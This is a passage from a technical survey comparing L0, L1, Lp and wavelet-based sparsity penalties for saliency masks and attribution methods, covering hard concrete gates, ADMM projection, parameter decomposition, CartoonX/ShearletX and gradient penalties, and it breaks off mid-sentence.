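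The 2019 version has lasted better as a baseline than the 2017 one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes both and credits the area constraint with avoiding sensitivity to the penalty weight. Byra and Skibbe (2025) compared their masks with extremal perturbations. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison and adds iGOS++, a later mask method with L1 and smoothness terms, but does not include the 2017 mask.

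Their own method, SEAMS, makes the area budget a variable that the optimizer adjusts and penalizes. In one test, they kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from the surroundings. On a vision transformer, a type of network newer than the 2019 masks, the average class probability was 74.2% for SEAMS, 42.8% for iGOS++ and 23.7% for extremal perturbations. Integrated gradients, which use no mask, reached 51.0%. Running SEAMS for 500 steps instead of 50 made its masks sparser but lowered its score on this test from 79.6% to 73.1%, because a sparser mask ranks fewer of the pixels the test has to choose from.

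## Counting pixels: L0 masks compared with L1 masks

People who ask how many pixels a classifier needs usually mean something closer to the L0 norm of a mask than to its L1 norm. Gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly, so researchers have used random gates, projections and powers of the mask values instead. In a direct comparison on retinal images, L0 masks did as well as L1 masks or slightly better, but the experiment's design made a large difference unlikely.

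### Why L0 has no useful gradient

The L0 norm is constant wherever the mask values are non-zero, and it jumps when one of them reaches zero. Adding an L0 penalty to a mask objective therefore doesn't change the steps gradient descent takes, whatever the penalty's weight.

Trying every possible mask isn't practical, because there are more than $10^{22}$ ways to choose ten pixels from a 28 by 28 image. Trędowicz and colleagues gave this combinatorial problem as their reason for optimizing a soft mask, with values anywhere between 0 and 1, instead of a discrete set of pixels.

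A soft mask can end up nearly binary if the objective discourages values between 0 and 1. *EXP-CAM* (2025) does this with the penalty $\|m - m^2\|_1$. Each pixel adds $m(1-m)$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5. Four pixels with a mask value of 0.25 add a total of 0.75, while one fully visible pixel adds nothing.

The same method rounds the mask values to 0 or 1. Rounding also has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the method computes gradients as if the values had not been rounded. This trick, called the straight-through estimator, gives the optimizer an approximate direction to follow.

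### Random gates

*Neural Image Compression and Explanation* (Li and Ji, 2019) gives each pixel a random gate that is either open (1) or closed (0). If the gate of pixel $j$ opens with probability $\pi_j$, the expected number of open gates is $\sum_j \pi_j$. This sum changes smoothly with the probabilities, so gradient descent can lower the expected L0 norm even though it can't lower the count itself. The expected loss is an average over masks, so minimizing it lowers an upper bound on the original problem's minimum, which is the loss of the best single mask.

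The sum of the probabilities is also their L1 norm, but the classifier receives something different from the gates than from an L1 mask. An L1 mask with four pixels at quarter strength always shows it four faint pixels. Four gates that each open a quarter of the time show it one full-strength pixel on average, and none about 32% of the time. If the classifier needs a particular pixel, the optimizer has to keep that pixel's gate open almost all the time.

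The classification loss remains a problem, because a gate that can only be open or closed passes no gradient back to its probability. Li and Ji solved this with the hard concrete distribution, which they took from earlier work. Each gate has one adjustable number, $\log\alpha$. To draw a value for the gate, the method picks a random number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right)(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, s)),$$

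where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The usual settings are $\beta = 2/3$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$. They stretch the range of the sigmoid to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and the last step then clips everything below 0 to exactly 0 and everything above 1 to exactly 1. All the randomness comes from $u$, so a gradient can pass through the formula to $\log\alpha$.

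The probability that a gate is non-zero has a simple form, which gives the full objective for one image:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\mathrm{loss}(f(x\odot z), y)\big] + \lambda_1\sum_j \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha_j - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{smoothness}.$$

With the usual settings, a gate with $\log\alpha = 0$ is exactly 0 in 17% of draws, exactly 1 in another 17%, and between 0 and 1 in the rest. The penalty depends only on how often the gate is non-zero, so a pixel with a gate value of 0.2 counts as much as one with a value of 1. After training, a fixed mask replaces the random one and is exactly 0 wherever the gate was 0 in at least half of the draws.

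The smoothness term penalizes differences between neighbouring gates. Li and Ji computed it from the probability that a gate is non-zero, which they treated as the gate's average value. At $\log\alpha = 0$, however, the average is 0.5 and the probability is 0.83.

### What the gates achieved in 2019

Li and Ji trained a small network to produce the values of $\log\alpha$ for any image, instead of optimizing a separate mask for each image. The classifier's weights stayed fixed. This made the method fast. It produced masks for 1,000 photographs in 0.59 seconds, compared with 13.94 seconds for plain gradient maps.

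On handwritten digits, a weight of $\lambda_1 = 1$ gave masks almost identical to the digits themselves, and a weight of 30 left only parts of the strokes. These masks needed no smoothness term. On Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, Li and Ji replaced the highest-scoring pixels with random values, and accuracy fell much faster than when they replaced randomly chosen pixels. Accuracy fell little when they replaced the pixels scored highest by gradient maps or by two other methods.

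Li and Ji also used the masks to compress photographs. Pixels under the mask kept full resolution, and the rest became single-colour blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The average file shrank from 87 to 54 kilobytes, and accuracy fell from 78.30% to 74.95%. Reducing the resolution of the whole photograph by the same factor lowered accuracy to 30.83%. For the compression result, they retrained the upper layers of the classifier together with the mask network, so the classifier could have learned to infer the class from the shape of the mask.

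Li and Ji thought the L0 penalty most likely caused the sharp edges of their masks. They didn't train a version with L1, so their results can't confirm this.

The mask networks were also too simple to reveal much about individual predictions. The one for Caltech256 had three small convolutions, so each mask value depended on a patch about 22 pixels wide in a 256-by-256-pixel photograph. Such a network can learn which textures usually affect the classifier's output, but it has no access to the classifier's prediction for a given photograph. In one example, the classifier mistook a hummingbird for a bread maker, and the mask covered both the bird and its feeder. The mask network would have produced the same mask if the classifier had recognized the bird, yet Li and Ji took the mask as an explanation of the mistake.

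### Cutting the mask back to a budget

Projection replaces the L0 penalty with an L0 budget. Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues used it in *SSplain* to explain a classifier for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. Their images show only the blood vessels of the retina, on a black background. For an image $X$ with the correct diagnosis $y$, the method solves

$$\min_M\; \mathrm{loss}(f(X\odot M), y) + \lambda\,\nu(M) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|M\|_p \le \alpha_p, \quad 0 \le M \le 1.$$

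Here $\nu$ is the total variation, and $p$ is either 0 or 1. The mask must also be zero wherever the image is black.

Gradient descent can deal with the loss and the smoothness term, but not with the pixel count. On its own, however, the count is easy to deal with. The nearest mask with at most $\alpha_0$ non-zero pixels is the one that keeps the $\alpha_0$ largest values and sets the others to zero. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) takes advantage of this by working with several copies of the mask. The copy $M$ follows the gradient, $M_1$ obeys the budget, and $M_2$ stays between 0 and 1. Two further arrays, $U_1$ and $U_2$, keep track of how far the copies disagree. Each round has three steps:

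1. Gradient descent adjusts $M$ to lower the loss, the total variation and the term $\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\|M - M_i + U_i\|_2^2$, which pulls $M$ towards the other two copies.
2. The method moves $M + U_1$ to the nearest mask within the budget, which becomes the new $M_1$. It clips $M + U_2$ to the range from 0 to 1 to get the new $M_2$.
3. It adds $\rho(M - M_i)$ to each $U_i$. Where two copies keep disagreeing, this correction builds up and the pull gets stronger.

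The L0 and L1 versions differ only in how they compute $M_1$. With L0, the method keeps the largest values as they are. With L1, it applies soft thresholding and chooses the threshold so that the total meets the budget.

Sunger and colleagues ran 50 rounds per image, with $\rho = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 10^{-5}$. A retinal image took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 222 seconds for the 2019 extremal perturbations method, which fixes the mask's area in a different way.

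The algorithm returns $M$, although $M_1$ is the copy that obeys the budget. For convex problems, ADMM makes the copies converge under fairly weak conditions. Neither a neural network nor an L0 budget is convex, so $M$ and $M_1$ may still differ after 50 rounds, and $M$ can then have more non-zero pixels than the budget allows.

### L0 against L1 on retinal images

The comparison used 100 test images of 224 by 224 pixels, which doctors had labelled as showing severe, intermediate or no disease. The L0 budget was half the non-zero pixels in each image. Sunger and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests and measured the classifier's accuracy at each step. They also checked how well the restored pixels formed connected vessels, and whether those pixels covered the twisted and widened vessels that doctors look for.

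L0 masks did as well as or better than L1 masks on every measure. Their advantage on the insertion and deletion tests was slight, and Sunger and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two kinds of map in their sample images. They published the results as averaged curves without a table of scores, so the advantage is hard to quantify. Both versions did better than all nine existing methods in the comparison.

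To make the two versions comparable, Sunger and colleagues reset the L1 budget in every round to the sum of the $\alpha_0$ largest values of $M + U_1$. The following table shows the effect on some four-pixel masks with an L0 budget of two pixels.

| Values before the projection | After the L0 step | L1 budget | After the L1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 0.77, 0.47, 0.27, 0 |
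| 0.9, 0.8, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0 | 1.7 | 0.875, 0.775, 0.025, 0.025 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

After each projection, the L0 and L1 masks have the same total but keep different numbers of pixels. The L1 step lowers every pixel, so it must keep more than $\alpha_0$ pixels to match the total that the $\alpha_0$ largest had before the step, provided that no value is negative and more than $\alpha_0$ values are non-zero beforehand. If the mask is uniform, the L1 step removes no pixels and only makes them fainter. The budget also changes with the mask, whereas an ordinary L1 budget would set a fixed limit on the total.

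The experiment compares L0 with an L1 version that can keep more pixels. This may have helped L1. In another test, when Sunger and colleagues lowered the L0 budget from 50% of the non-zero pixels to 25%, 12.5% and 10%, the maps did worse on both insertion and deletion, and the highlighted vessels became less connected.

The measures also made a close result more likely. They all depend on the order in which the maps rank the pixels, and neither projection changes the order of the pixels it keeps. The two versions can rank pixels differently only if the projections lead gradient descent to different masks. Counting the non-zero pixels in the returned maps, or giving the classifier the masked images, would have tested the two norms better.

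Sunger and colleagues also describe their comparison with extremal perturbations as L0 against L1. But extremal perturbations compares the sorted mask values with a template of zeros and ones, so we can learn little about L1 from this comparison.

### How much the vessels contribute

Much of the sparsity comes from requiring the mask to be zero on the black background. If vessels covered a tenth of an image, this rule would remove 90% of the pixels, and the budget would remove only another 5%. The rule doesn't affect the classification loss, because the method multiplies the image by the mask, and a black pixel stays black whatever its mask value.

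It affects the comparison with other methods. Restoring a black pixel to a black image changes nothing, so a method that gives high scores to the background wastes steps in the insertion test. Most of the other methods had no mechanism for avoiding the background. Input×Gradient is an exception because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, which gives black pixels a score of zero.

Sunger and colleagues ran an ablation study in which removing either the L0 budget or the total variation penalty made the results worse. They kept the vessel rule in every version, so the study doesn't measure the rule's contribution. They did drop the rule for a few sample images, and the masks still stayed on the vessels.

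The results also depended on the optimization's starting mask, which was proportional to the brightness of the image, so brighter vessels began with higher scores. Starting from a uniform mask gave worse results on every measure, even with 400 rounds instead of 50. Some of what the maps show may therefore come from the image and not from the classifier.

On MNIST, the handwritten digits, the L0 version came first on both insertion and deletion. The method did less well on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. On 500 test images, with a budget of a quarter of the non-zero pixels, the L0 version had the best insertion results. It lost on deletion to Input×Gradient and to occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the output, but both did much worse on insertion. The L0 mask has an advantage on insertion because its objective rewards pixels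 that are enough for the right answer when the rest of the image is black. It does not reward finding all the pixels whose removal would hurt the prediction.

### Powers of p up to 1

The penalty $\sum_i |m_i|^p$, with $p$ between 0 and 1, favours crisp masks as L0 does, but it has a gradient wherever the entries are not zero. The drawback is the steep slope near zero. With $p = 0.4$, the slope is 6.3 at $m_i = 0.01$, compared with 0.4 at $m_i = 1$. An entry that becomes small early in the optimization is likely to stay small, even if the model's output turns out to depend on it.

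Recent work on interpretability has tried such penalties on parts of a network instead of parts of an image. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. It splits the weights $\theta$ of a network into components $P_1, \dots, P_C$ that add up to $\theta$, and tries to arrange them so that the network needs only a few components for any one input. Each component gets a score similar to those in a gradient map:

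$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial \theta_k}\,P_{c,k}\Big)^2}.$$

The score estimates how much the network's $d$ outputs would change without component $c$.

Ideally, Braun and colleagues would minimize the number of non-zero scores, because a short description of what the network does with an input only has to list the active components. With 100 components and 8 bits per score, a full list takes 800 bits, while a list of the scores and labels of three active components takes about 44.

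Since this count has no useful gradient, Braun and colleagues tried two substitutes. The first, top-k, runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. The second adds the penalty $\sum_c A_c(x)^p$, with $p$ no greater than 1. In early trials the penalty worked less well than top-k "for unknown reasons", but they did not explore it thoroughly, so this is weak evidence against Lp penalties in general.

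The value of $p$ may have mattered. The components add up to $\theta$, so if a network has one output, their signed contributions always add up to the same total. When none of the contributions is negative, a penalty with $p = 1$ therefore has no effect on the choice of decomposition, and $p$ has to be less than 1.

### From top-k back to Lp

Top-k soon proved difficult to use because researchers had to choose the number of active components in advance, and the results depended heavily on that number. Components outside the top k also received no gradient, so training couldn't easily correct a wrong choice of components.

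*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) therefore returned to an Lp penalty, but no longer applied it to gradient-based scores. Small networks predict an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each component. The method then multiplies the component by a random number between $g$ and 1, and training requires the output to stay about the same. Any part of the component can thus be removed without harm if $g$ is 0, but the component has to stay intact if $g$ is 1. The penalty is $\sum_c g_c^p$, with $p = 1$ for the smallest test networks and $p = 2$ for the others.

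Bushnaq and colleagues argued that a power of 2 doesn't spread the scores out here, as it normally would. If training split a necessary component in two, the network would need both halves, so each would have an importance close to 1 and the total penalty would double. In this method, then, the random removals help keep the scores concentrated, which elsewhere depends more on the choice of norm. An ordinary pixel mask has no such safeguard, since two pixels at half strength may serve the classifier as well as one at full strength.

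For the next version, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters. They tested each decomposition with both random removals and removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. They lowered $p$ steadily from 2 to 0.4 over 400,000 training steps, passing 1 at step 250,000, because a large $p$ is easier to optimize and a small one is closer to L0. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty at the beginning, but 0.40 at the end. The penalty on small importances therefore becomes large late in training, after the components have had time to form.

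At the end of training, 9,972 components were in use across all the data, and an average of 205 had non-zero importance at any one position in a text. Keeping only those with non-zero importance raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. With all the components kept, the loss was 2.72, so most of the increase came from leaving components out.

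None of these three studies tested the penalties on pixels, so it is unclear whether lowering $p$ gradually would improve saliency masks. It would still require choosing a weight. In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues had found that results were much less sensitive to the weight of the Lp penalty than to the number of components in top-k. With the language model, however, the weight became one of the most sensitive settings. Too high a weight ruined the reconstruction, and too low a weight left too many components active.

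## An L1 penalty on wavelet coefficients instead of pixels

An image can be written as a sum of wavelets, which are small patterns of light and dark at many sizes and positions. A sparse mask can therefore keep a few wavelets instead of a few pixels. An L1 penalty on such a mask produces a simplified image that stays sharp only where the classifier needs detail. These masks create few false edges and need no smoothness penalty, but they are hard to compare with ordinary saliency maps, and much of the evidence for them comes from measures that their inventors designed.

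### The smallest set that keeps the output

The idea grew out of rate-distortion explanations, which Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*. Keep the inputs in some set $S$, give all the others random values, and measure how far the classifier's score $\Phi$ moves on average:

$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Phi(x) - \Phi(y)\big)^2\Big],$$

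where $y$ equals the image $x$ on $S$ and is random elsewhere. The explanation is the smallest set whose distortion $D(S)$ stays below a chosen limit. The name comes from the theory of lossy compression, which trades the size of a file (the rate) against the error in what it reproduces (the distortion). Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game rewards a high class score, whereas here a set that pushes the score far above its original value counts as a bad explanation.

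Finding the smallest set is extremely hard in the worst case. Suppose all inputs and outputs are 0 or 1, and we ask whether fixing some set of $k$ inputs keeps the output the same with probability at least $\delta$. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) proves that for $1/2 \le \delta < 1$, this question is complete for the class NP<sup>PP</sup>, which most researchers believe to be much harder than NP. Even checking one proposed set is difficult, because the probability is taken over all the ways of filling in the other inputs.

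Approximate answers are no easier to guarantee. Keeping all $d$ inputs gives a set at most $d$ times as large as the smallest possible one. Macdonald and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With 50,000 inputs and $\alpha = 0.1$, that factor is about 17,000. The proof uses specially constructed circuits, so networks trained on photographs may be easier to explain.

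They therefore replaced the set with a mask $s$ of values between 0 and 1, and the size of the set with an L1 penalty:

$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\; D(s) + \lambda\|s\|_1.$$

The L1 version has no general guarantee either, so only experiments can show how well it works. Macdonald and colleagues tested it on 50 handwritten digits and 50 small colour photographs by starting from random images and restoring the original pixels in order of their scores. On the digits, distortion fell fastest with their method. On the photographs it also fell fastest at first, but it did not stay the lowest throughout. They had expected this because a sparse map ranks only a few pixels.

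### What counts as few depends on the units

Haar wavelets, the simplest kind, compare the brightness of neighbouring blocks. The table shows two rows of eight pixels, measured first as pixels and then as Haar coefficients, each of which is the amount of one wavelet in the row.

| Row of pixels | Non-zero pixels | Non-zero coefficients | L1 norm of pixels | L1 norm of coefficients | L2 norm of either |
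|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 15.3 | 8 |

The first row needs only two Haar coefficients, an overall average and one difference between its halves. The single bright pixel needs four, the average and one difference at each of three sizes. The L2 norm is the same for pixels and Haar coefficients because switching between them amounts to a rotation, which doesn't change a vector's length. L0 and L1 can change, so choosing whether to penalize pixels or coefficients also means choosing which explanations count as simple.

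Photographs are more like the first row, with fairly even areas separated by edges. *On the sample complexity of Fourier compressed sensing* (2026) notes that real images are rarely sparse as pixels. In two dimensions, wavelets record horizontal, vertical and diagonal contrasts at each size, and a small blurred copy of the image holds what is left. For a 256 by 256 pixel image and five sizes, the blurred copy has 64 values, and the finest contrasts take up 49,152 of the 65,536 coefficients (ignoring padding at the borders).

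### CartoonX

Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, moved the rate-distortion mask from pixels to wavelets. Their method, CartoonX, solves

$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^k}\; \mathbb{E}_v\Big[d\big(\Phi(x),\, \Phi(\mathcal{T}^{-1}(s\odot h + (1-s)\odot v))\big)\Big] + \lambda\|s\|_1.$$

Here $h$ contains the wavelet coefficients of the image, and $\mathcal{T}^{-1}$ turns coefficients back into pixels. The noise $v$ has the same average and spread as the coefficients at each scale. The function $d$ measures the change in the output, for example as the squared change in the class probability.

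The penalty falls on the mask, so keeping a coefficient adds $\lambda$ to the objective whether it affects a thousand pixels or four. In the experiments, $\lambda$ times the number of mask entries was between 20 and 80. Keeping the whole image therefore adds 20 to 80 to the objective, but keeping the 64 values of the blurred copy adds only 0.02 to 0.08. The penalty is small for smooth areas and large for sharp detail, so an edge that survives in the final picture was probably needed for the classification, while the lost details of a blurred area were not.

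CartoonX produces a greyscale picture with some parts sharp and others blurred. Rate-distortion masks on pixels are scattered and jittery, while masks with a total variation penalty are smooth blobs that show everything inside them. Kolek and colleagues warn against reading the CartoonX picture as a heatmap, since brightness isn't a score. For a photograph that a network correctly labelled "basketball", the player and the basket stayed visible but the crowd did not. Another network labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX picture the dog looked like a baby. This could explain the mistake, but a viewer who knows the label was "diaper" may also be quick to see a baby in a blurred shape.

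The test, on 100 ImageNet photographs, kept the highest-scoring coefficients or pixels and randomized the rest. Distortion fell fastest for CartoonX when few components were kept. CartoonX also had lower distortion and a sparser mask than the pixel version at every penalty weight plotted. Wavelets in random order did no better than pixels in random order, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come from using wavelets alone. But a random choice draws three quarters of its coefficients from the finest details. Ranking the coefficients by size, as image compression does, would have been a harder baseline to beat.

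A wavelet explanation took 45.10 seconds, compared with 34.09 for the pixel version and 0.48 for integrated gradients. The choice of wavelet made little difference to the pictures, except that Haar wavelets produced pictures made of large squares.

### False edges

A pixel mask can create an edge wherever a kept pixel meets a removed one. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a mask without smoothness constraints turned a photograph of a barn into a drawing of a different barn. The classifier still recognized a barn, but from lines that weren't in the photograph. Smoothness constraints prevent this, but they leave irrelevant background in the explanation.

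Masking wavelet coefficients avoids most of the problem. At an edge, the coefficients stay fairly large as the wavelets get smaller, while in a smooth area they shrink quickly. Multiplying them by mask values between 0 and 1 can't make them shrink more slowly, so it can't turn a smooth area into an edge. Kolek and colleagues proved this for images with unlimited resolution. The result holds only approximately for real images, whose resolution is finite.

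The argument also depends on the wavelets being smooth, which Haar wavelets aren't. Removing the finest Haar coefficients from the ramp (1, 2, 3, 4) gives (1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5), which has one step of 2 instead of three steps of 1. The squares in the Haar version of CartoonX are false edges of this kind.

Their own method, ShearletX, uses shearlets, which are elongated wavelets at many different angles. These fit the edges of objects better, and a picture made of smooth areas and edges needs considerably fewer of them than of ordinary wavelets. The objective has two L1 penalties:

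$$\max_m\; \mathbb{E}_u\big[\Phi_c(\mathcal{S}^{-1}(m\odot \mathcal{S}x + (1-m)\odot u))\big] - \lambda_1\|m\|_1 - \lambda_2\|\mathcal{S}^{-1}(m\odot \mathcal{S}x)\|_1,$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ computes the shearlet coefficients, $\Phi_c$ is the class probability and $u$ is noise. The first penalty limits the number of shearlets, as in CartoonX. The second adds up the pixel values of the resulting picture and is there to remove CartoonX's blurred areas. A single coarse coefficient hardly affects the first penalty but can brighten a thousand pixels or more, which the second penalty does register. Black pixels add nothing to it, so it should also make dark objects cheaper to show than bright ones.

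To separate the effect of the second penalty from that of shearlets, Kolek and colleagues also tried the same objective with ordinary wavelets and called it WaveletX. With $\lambda_2 = 0$, WaveletX is the same as CartoonX. In their examples, the second penalty removed the blur, and shearlets made the remaining edges crisper.

### Measuring false edges and conciseness

They proposed two measures. The hallucination score is the number of edge pixels that appear in the explanation but not in the image, divided by the number of edge pixels in the image. The conciseness-preciseness score is

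$$\mathrm{CP} = \frac{\text{share of the class probability retained}}{\text{share of the image information retained}}.$$

They measured information by the entropy of the coefficients, the L1 norm of the coefficients, and the L1 norm of the pixels. The first two measures use each method's own units, so shearlets gain no advantage merely from describing images compactly.

The CP score is a ratio, so it can favour explanations that are too small. An explanation that keeps 90% of the probability with 10% of the information scores 9. One that keeps 50% of the probability with 2% of the information scores 25, although the classifier may no longer recognize the object.

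The main comparison used 500 ImageNet photographs and the classifier ResNet-18. Kolek and colleagues published the scores as scatter plots, so the results are easier to rank than to quantify:

- Pixel masks without smoothness constraints had extremely high hallucination scores, but also the highest CP score when entropy measured the information.
- Extremal perturbations, the smooth pixel masks with a fixed area, had almost no false edges. Their CP scores were clearly lower than those of ShearletX.
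- ShearletX and WaveletX had somewhat more false edges than the smooth masks. ShearletX beat WaveletX on all three CP scores and slightly on hallucination.

A hallucination score of around 0.01 means very few visible false edges. The ranking was similar for another classifier and for smooth masks covering 5%, 10% or 20% of the image. The hallucination score may be biased because its edge detector was itself built from shearlets. Kolek and colleagues chose this detector because it found edges more reliably than a standard one.

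Insertion and deletion tests suit ShearletX poorly. On 50 photographs, restoring its top shearlets raised the class probability quickly, but the probability collapsed after that. Most mask values were probably zero, so the test restored the remaining shearlets in arbitrary order. When the researchers weakened both penalties and ranked pixels by their brightness in the explanation, ShearletX had the best insertion curve on two of three classifiers. ShearletX took 54.26 seconds per explanation, compared with 7.99 for WaveletX and 11.61 for the smooth masks, partly because the shearlet transform produces 49 coefficients per pixel. The mask for a 256-by-256 image therefore has 3.2 million values.

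### Wavelets without the mask

Later work has kept the wavelets but mostly dropped the optimized mask. *RW-Net* (2025) applies the idea behind CartoonX to training a classifier of three-dimensional point clouds rather than explaining a finished model. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) presents the Wavelet Attribution Method, which needs no sparsity penalty. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each wavelet coefficient. For Haar and similar wavelets, this is the ordinary input gradient expressed in the wavelet basis, with the same L2 norm.

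Switching from pixels to wavelets raised the insertion score of integrated gradients from 0.113 to 0.447 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and improved its deletion score from 0.113 to 0.049. Some of CartoonX's success may therefore come from the wavelets rather than the L1 penalty. Kasmi and colleagues also got identical insertion and deletion scores with three types of wavelet, even though the maps looked different, so these tests may miss much of what the choice of wavelet changes.

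*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) returns to the L1 penalty. The method divides an image into 16 by 16 patches, replaces random groups of them with a coarse version of the image, and records the class score each time. A regression then estimates each patch's effect on the score. It can represent these effects using single patches, Haar wavelets or a mixture of both, with one L1 penalty on all the coefficients.

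The L1 penalty thus determines whether a region is represented with patches or wavelets. The patch terms are scaled so that the penalty is lower with patches for small regions and with wavelets for large ones. If every patch in a 4-by-4 block has an effect of 1 and the block lines up with the wavelet grid, the coefficients have an L1 norm of 8 as patches and 10 as wavelets. For an 8-by-8 block, the norms are 32 and 16.

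To test the wavelets, Danese and colleagues compared three versions of the regression on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 127 random masks for each. One version scrambled the positions of the patches inside the wavelets. Agreement in the table is the average rank correlation between maps made with different random masks.

| Units | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG16 | Agreement, ResNet-50 | Agreement, VGG16 |
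|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches only | 0.667 | 0.587 | 0.440 | 0.445 |
| Patches and scrambled wavelets | 0.683 | 0.607 | 0.486 | 0.480 |
| Patches and wavelets | 0.690 | 0.617 | 0.530 | 0.524 |

Adding wavelets improved both insertion and agreement, and the regression needed only 51 or 46 masks to match the insertion score of patches alone. But about two thirds of the gain in insertion and about half of the gain in agreement remained after scrambling, so most of the improvement in insertion didn't depend on wavelets matching the layout of the image. With 1,023 masks, the wavelets also made deletion slightly worse, by 0.012 on ResNet-50 and 0.005 on VGG16, but this difference disappeared in a test that filled in the removed pixels differently. For images larger than the network's normal input, a separate search located the important regions, and the wavelets in the regression hardly mattered.

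The L1 penalty also gave many patches a score of exactly zero, so they could not be ranked against each other, like the unselected shearlets in ShearletX. Danese and colleagues broke the ties by adding a second map, made without a sparsity penalty, at a weight of 0.15. Leaving out the second map lowered the insertion score by 0.028 on ResNet-50 and 0.044 on VGG16. They compared their method with twelve others that perturb the input, but not with CartoonX or ShearletX.

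## L2 and L1 penalties on input gradients during training

Researchers can train a network to have simple input gradients instead of simplifying its saliency maps after training. An L2 penalty on the input gradients made the maps of small image classifiers look smoother. An L1 penalty made explanations much sparser on medical records and other tabular data, but hardly any sparser on colour photographs. One possible reason is that a network can lower either norm by shrinking all its gradients, which doesn't change the pattern of the map.

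### Double backpropagation

Drucker and Le Cun proposed an L2 penalty on input gradients in 1992 to help networks generalize to new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived it to make networks harder to fool and their gradients easier to read. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the objective is

$$\mathrm{loss}(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x\, \mathrm{loss}(f_\theta(x), y)\big\|_2^2.$$

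The loss was cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

A training step with a gradient penalty needs two backward passes, hence the name double backpropagation. The first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The second goes back through that calculation to find how each weight affects both the loss and the size of the gradient. In the 2017 experiments, the penalty slightly more than doubled the time per step, while adversarial training roughly tripled it.

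*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes the method as a quadratic penalty on the saliency map, since each pixel adds the square of its score. For the four-pixel map (4, 2, 1, 0.5), the penalty is 21.25, of which the first pixel contributes 16. The penalty therefore acts mainly on the highest scores and has little effect on the faint ones, which would have to become zero to make the map sparse.

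The penalized map is the gradient of the loss, while most saliency maps show the gradient of a class score. In a model with two classes and a single score, the two gradients have the same pattern. With more classes, the loss gradient mixes the gradients of all the class scores.

### Smoother maps, judged by eye

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and printed letters. They chose the penalty weight that gave the best accuracy on images altered to fool other networks, provided the network kept at least 97% of its normal accuracy. The penalized networks' gradients looked smoother and made more sense as a guide to which pixels to lighten or darken, though Ross and Doshi-Velez said they could not "make any quantitative claims" about this. In the later thesis, Ross called the gradients smaller and smoother, with fewer high-frequency artefacts.

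Unlike total variation, the L2 penalty never compares neighbouring pixels. It probably makes input gradients smoother in large part because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, as a linear model suggests. If two neighbouring pixels nearly always have the same brightness, weights of (3, −2) and (0.5, 0.5) give nearly the same output, but their squared L2 norms are 13 and 0.5. The penalty removes the large opposing weights, which would look like speckle in a saliency map.

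The only test with people was a pilot study with 11 participants, who saw no saliency maps. They saw 30 digits that an attack had altered until a network predicted a different digit, and named the two labels that seemed most plausible to them. Since such attacks follow the network's gradients, a network with meaningful gradients should lead to altered digits that look more like the digit it predicts.

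On handwritten digits, participants chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made with the penalized network, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary network. On house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Ross and Doshi-Velez also counted how often the network's mistake seemed reasonable. The rate was higher for the penalized network, at 41.8% against 26.0% on handwritten digits and 81.5% against 63.3% on house numbers, but the p-values were 0.07 and 0.08. This count also included images that participants found unrecognizable, so an attack that ruined the digit could count as a reasonable mistake.

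### An L1 penalty on patients' records

Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *The Neural LASSO*, replaced the L2 norm with L1. The name refers to the LASSO, a linear regression with an L1 penalty on its weights. They minimized

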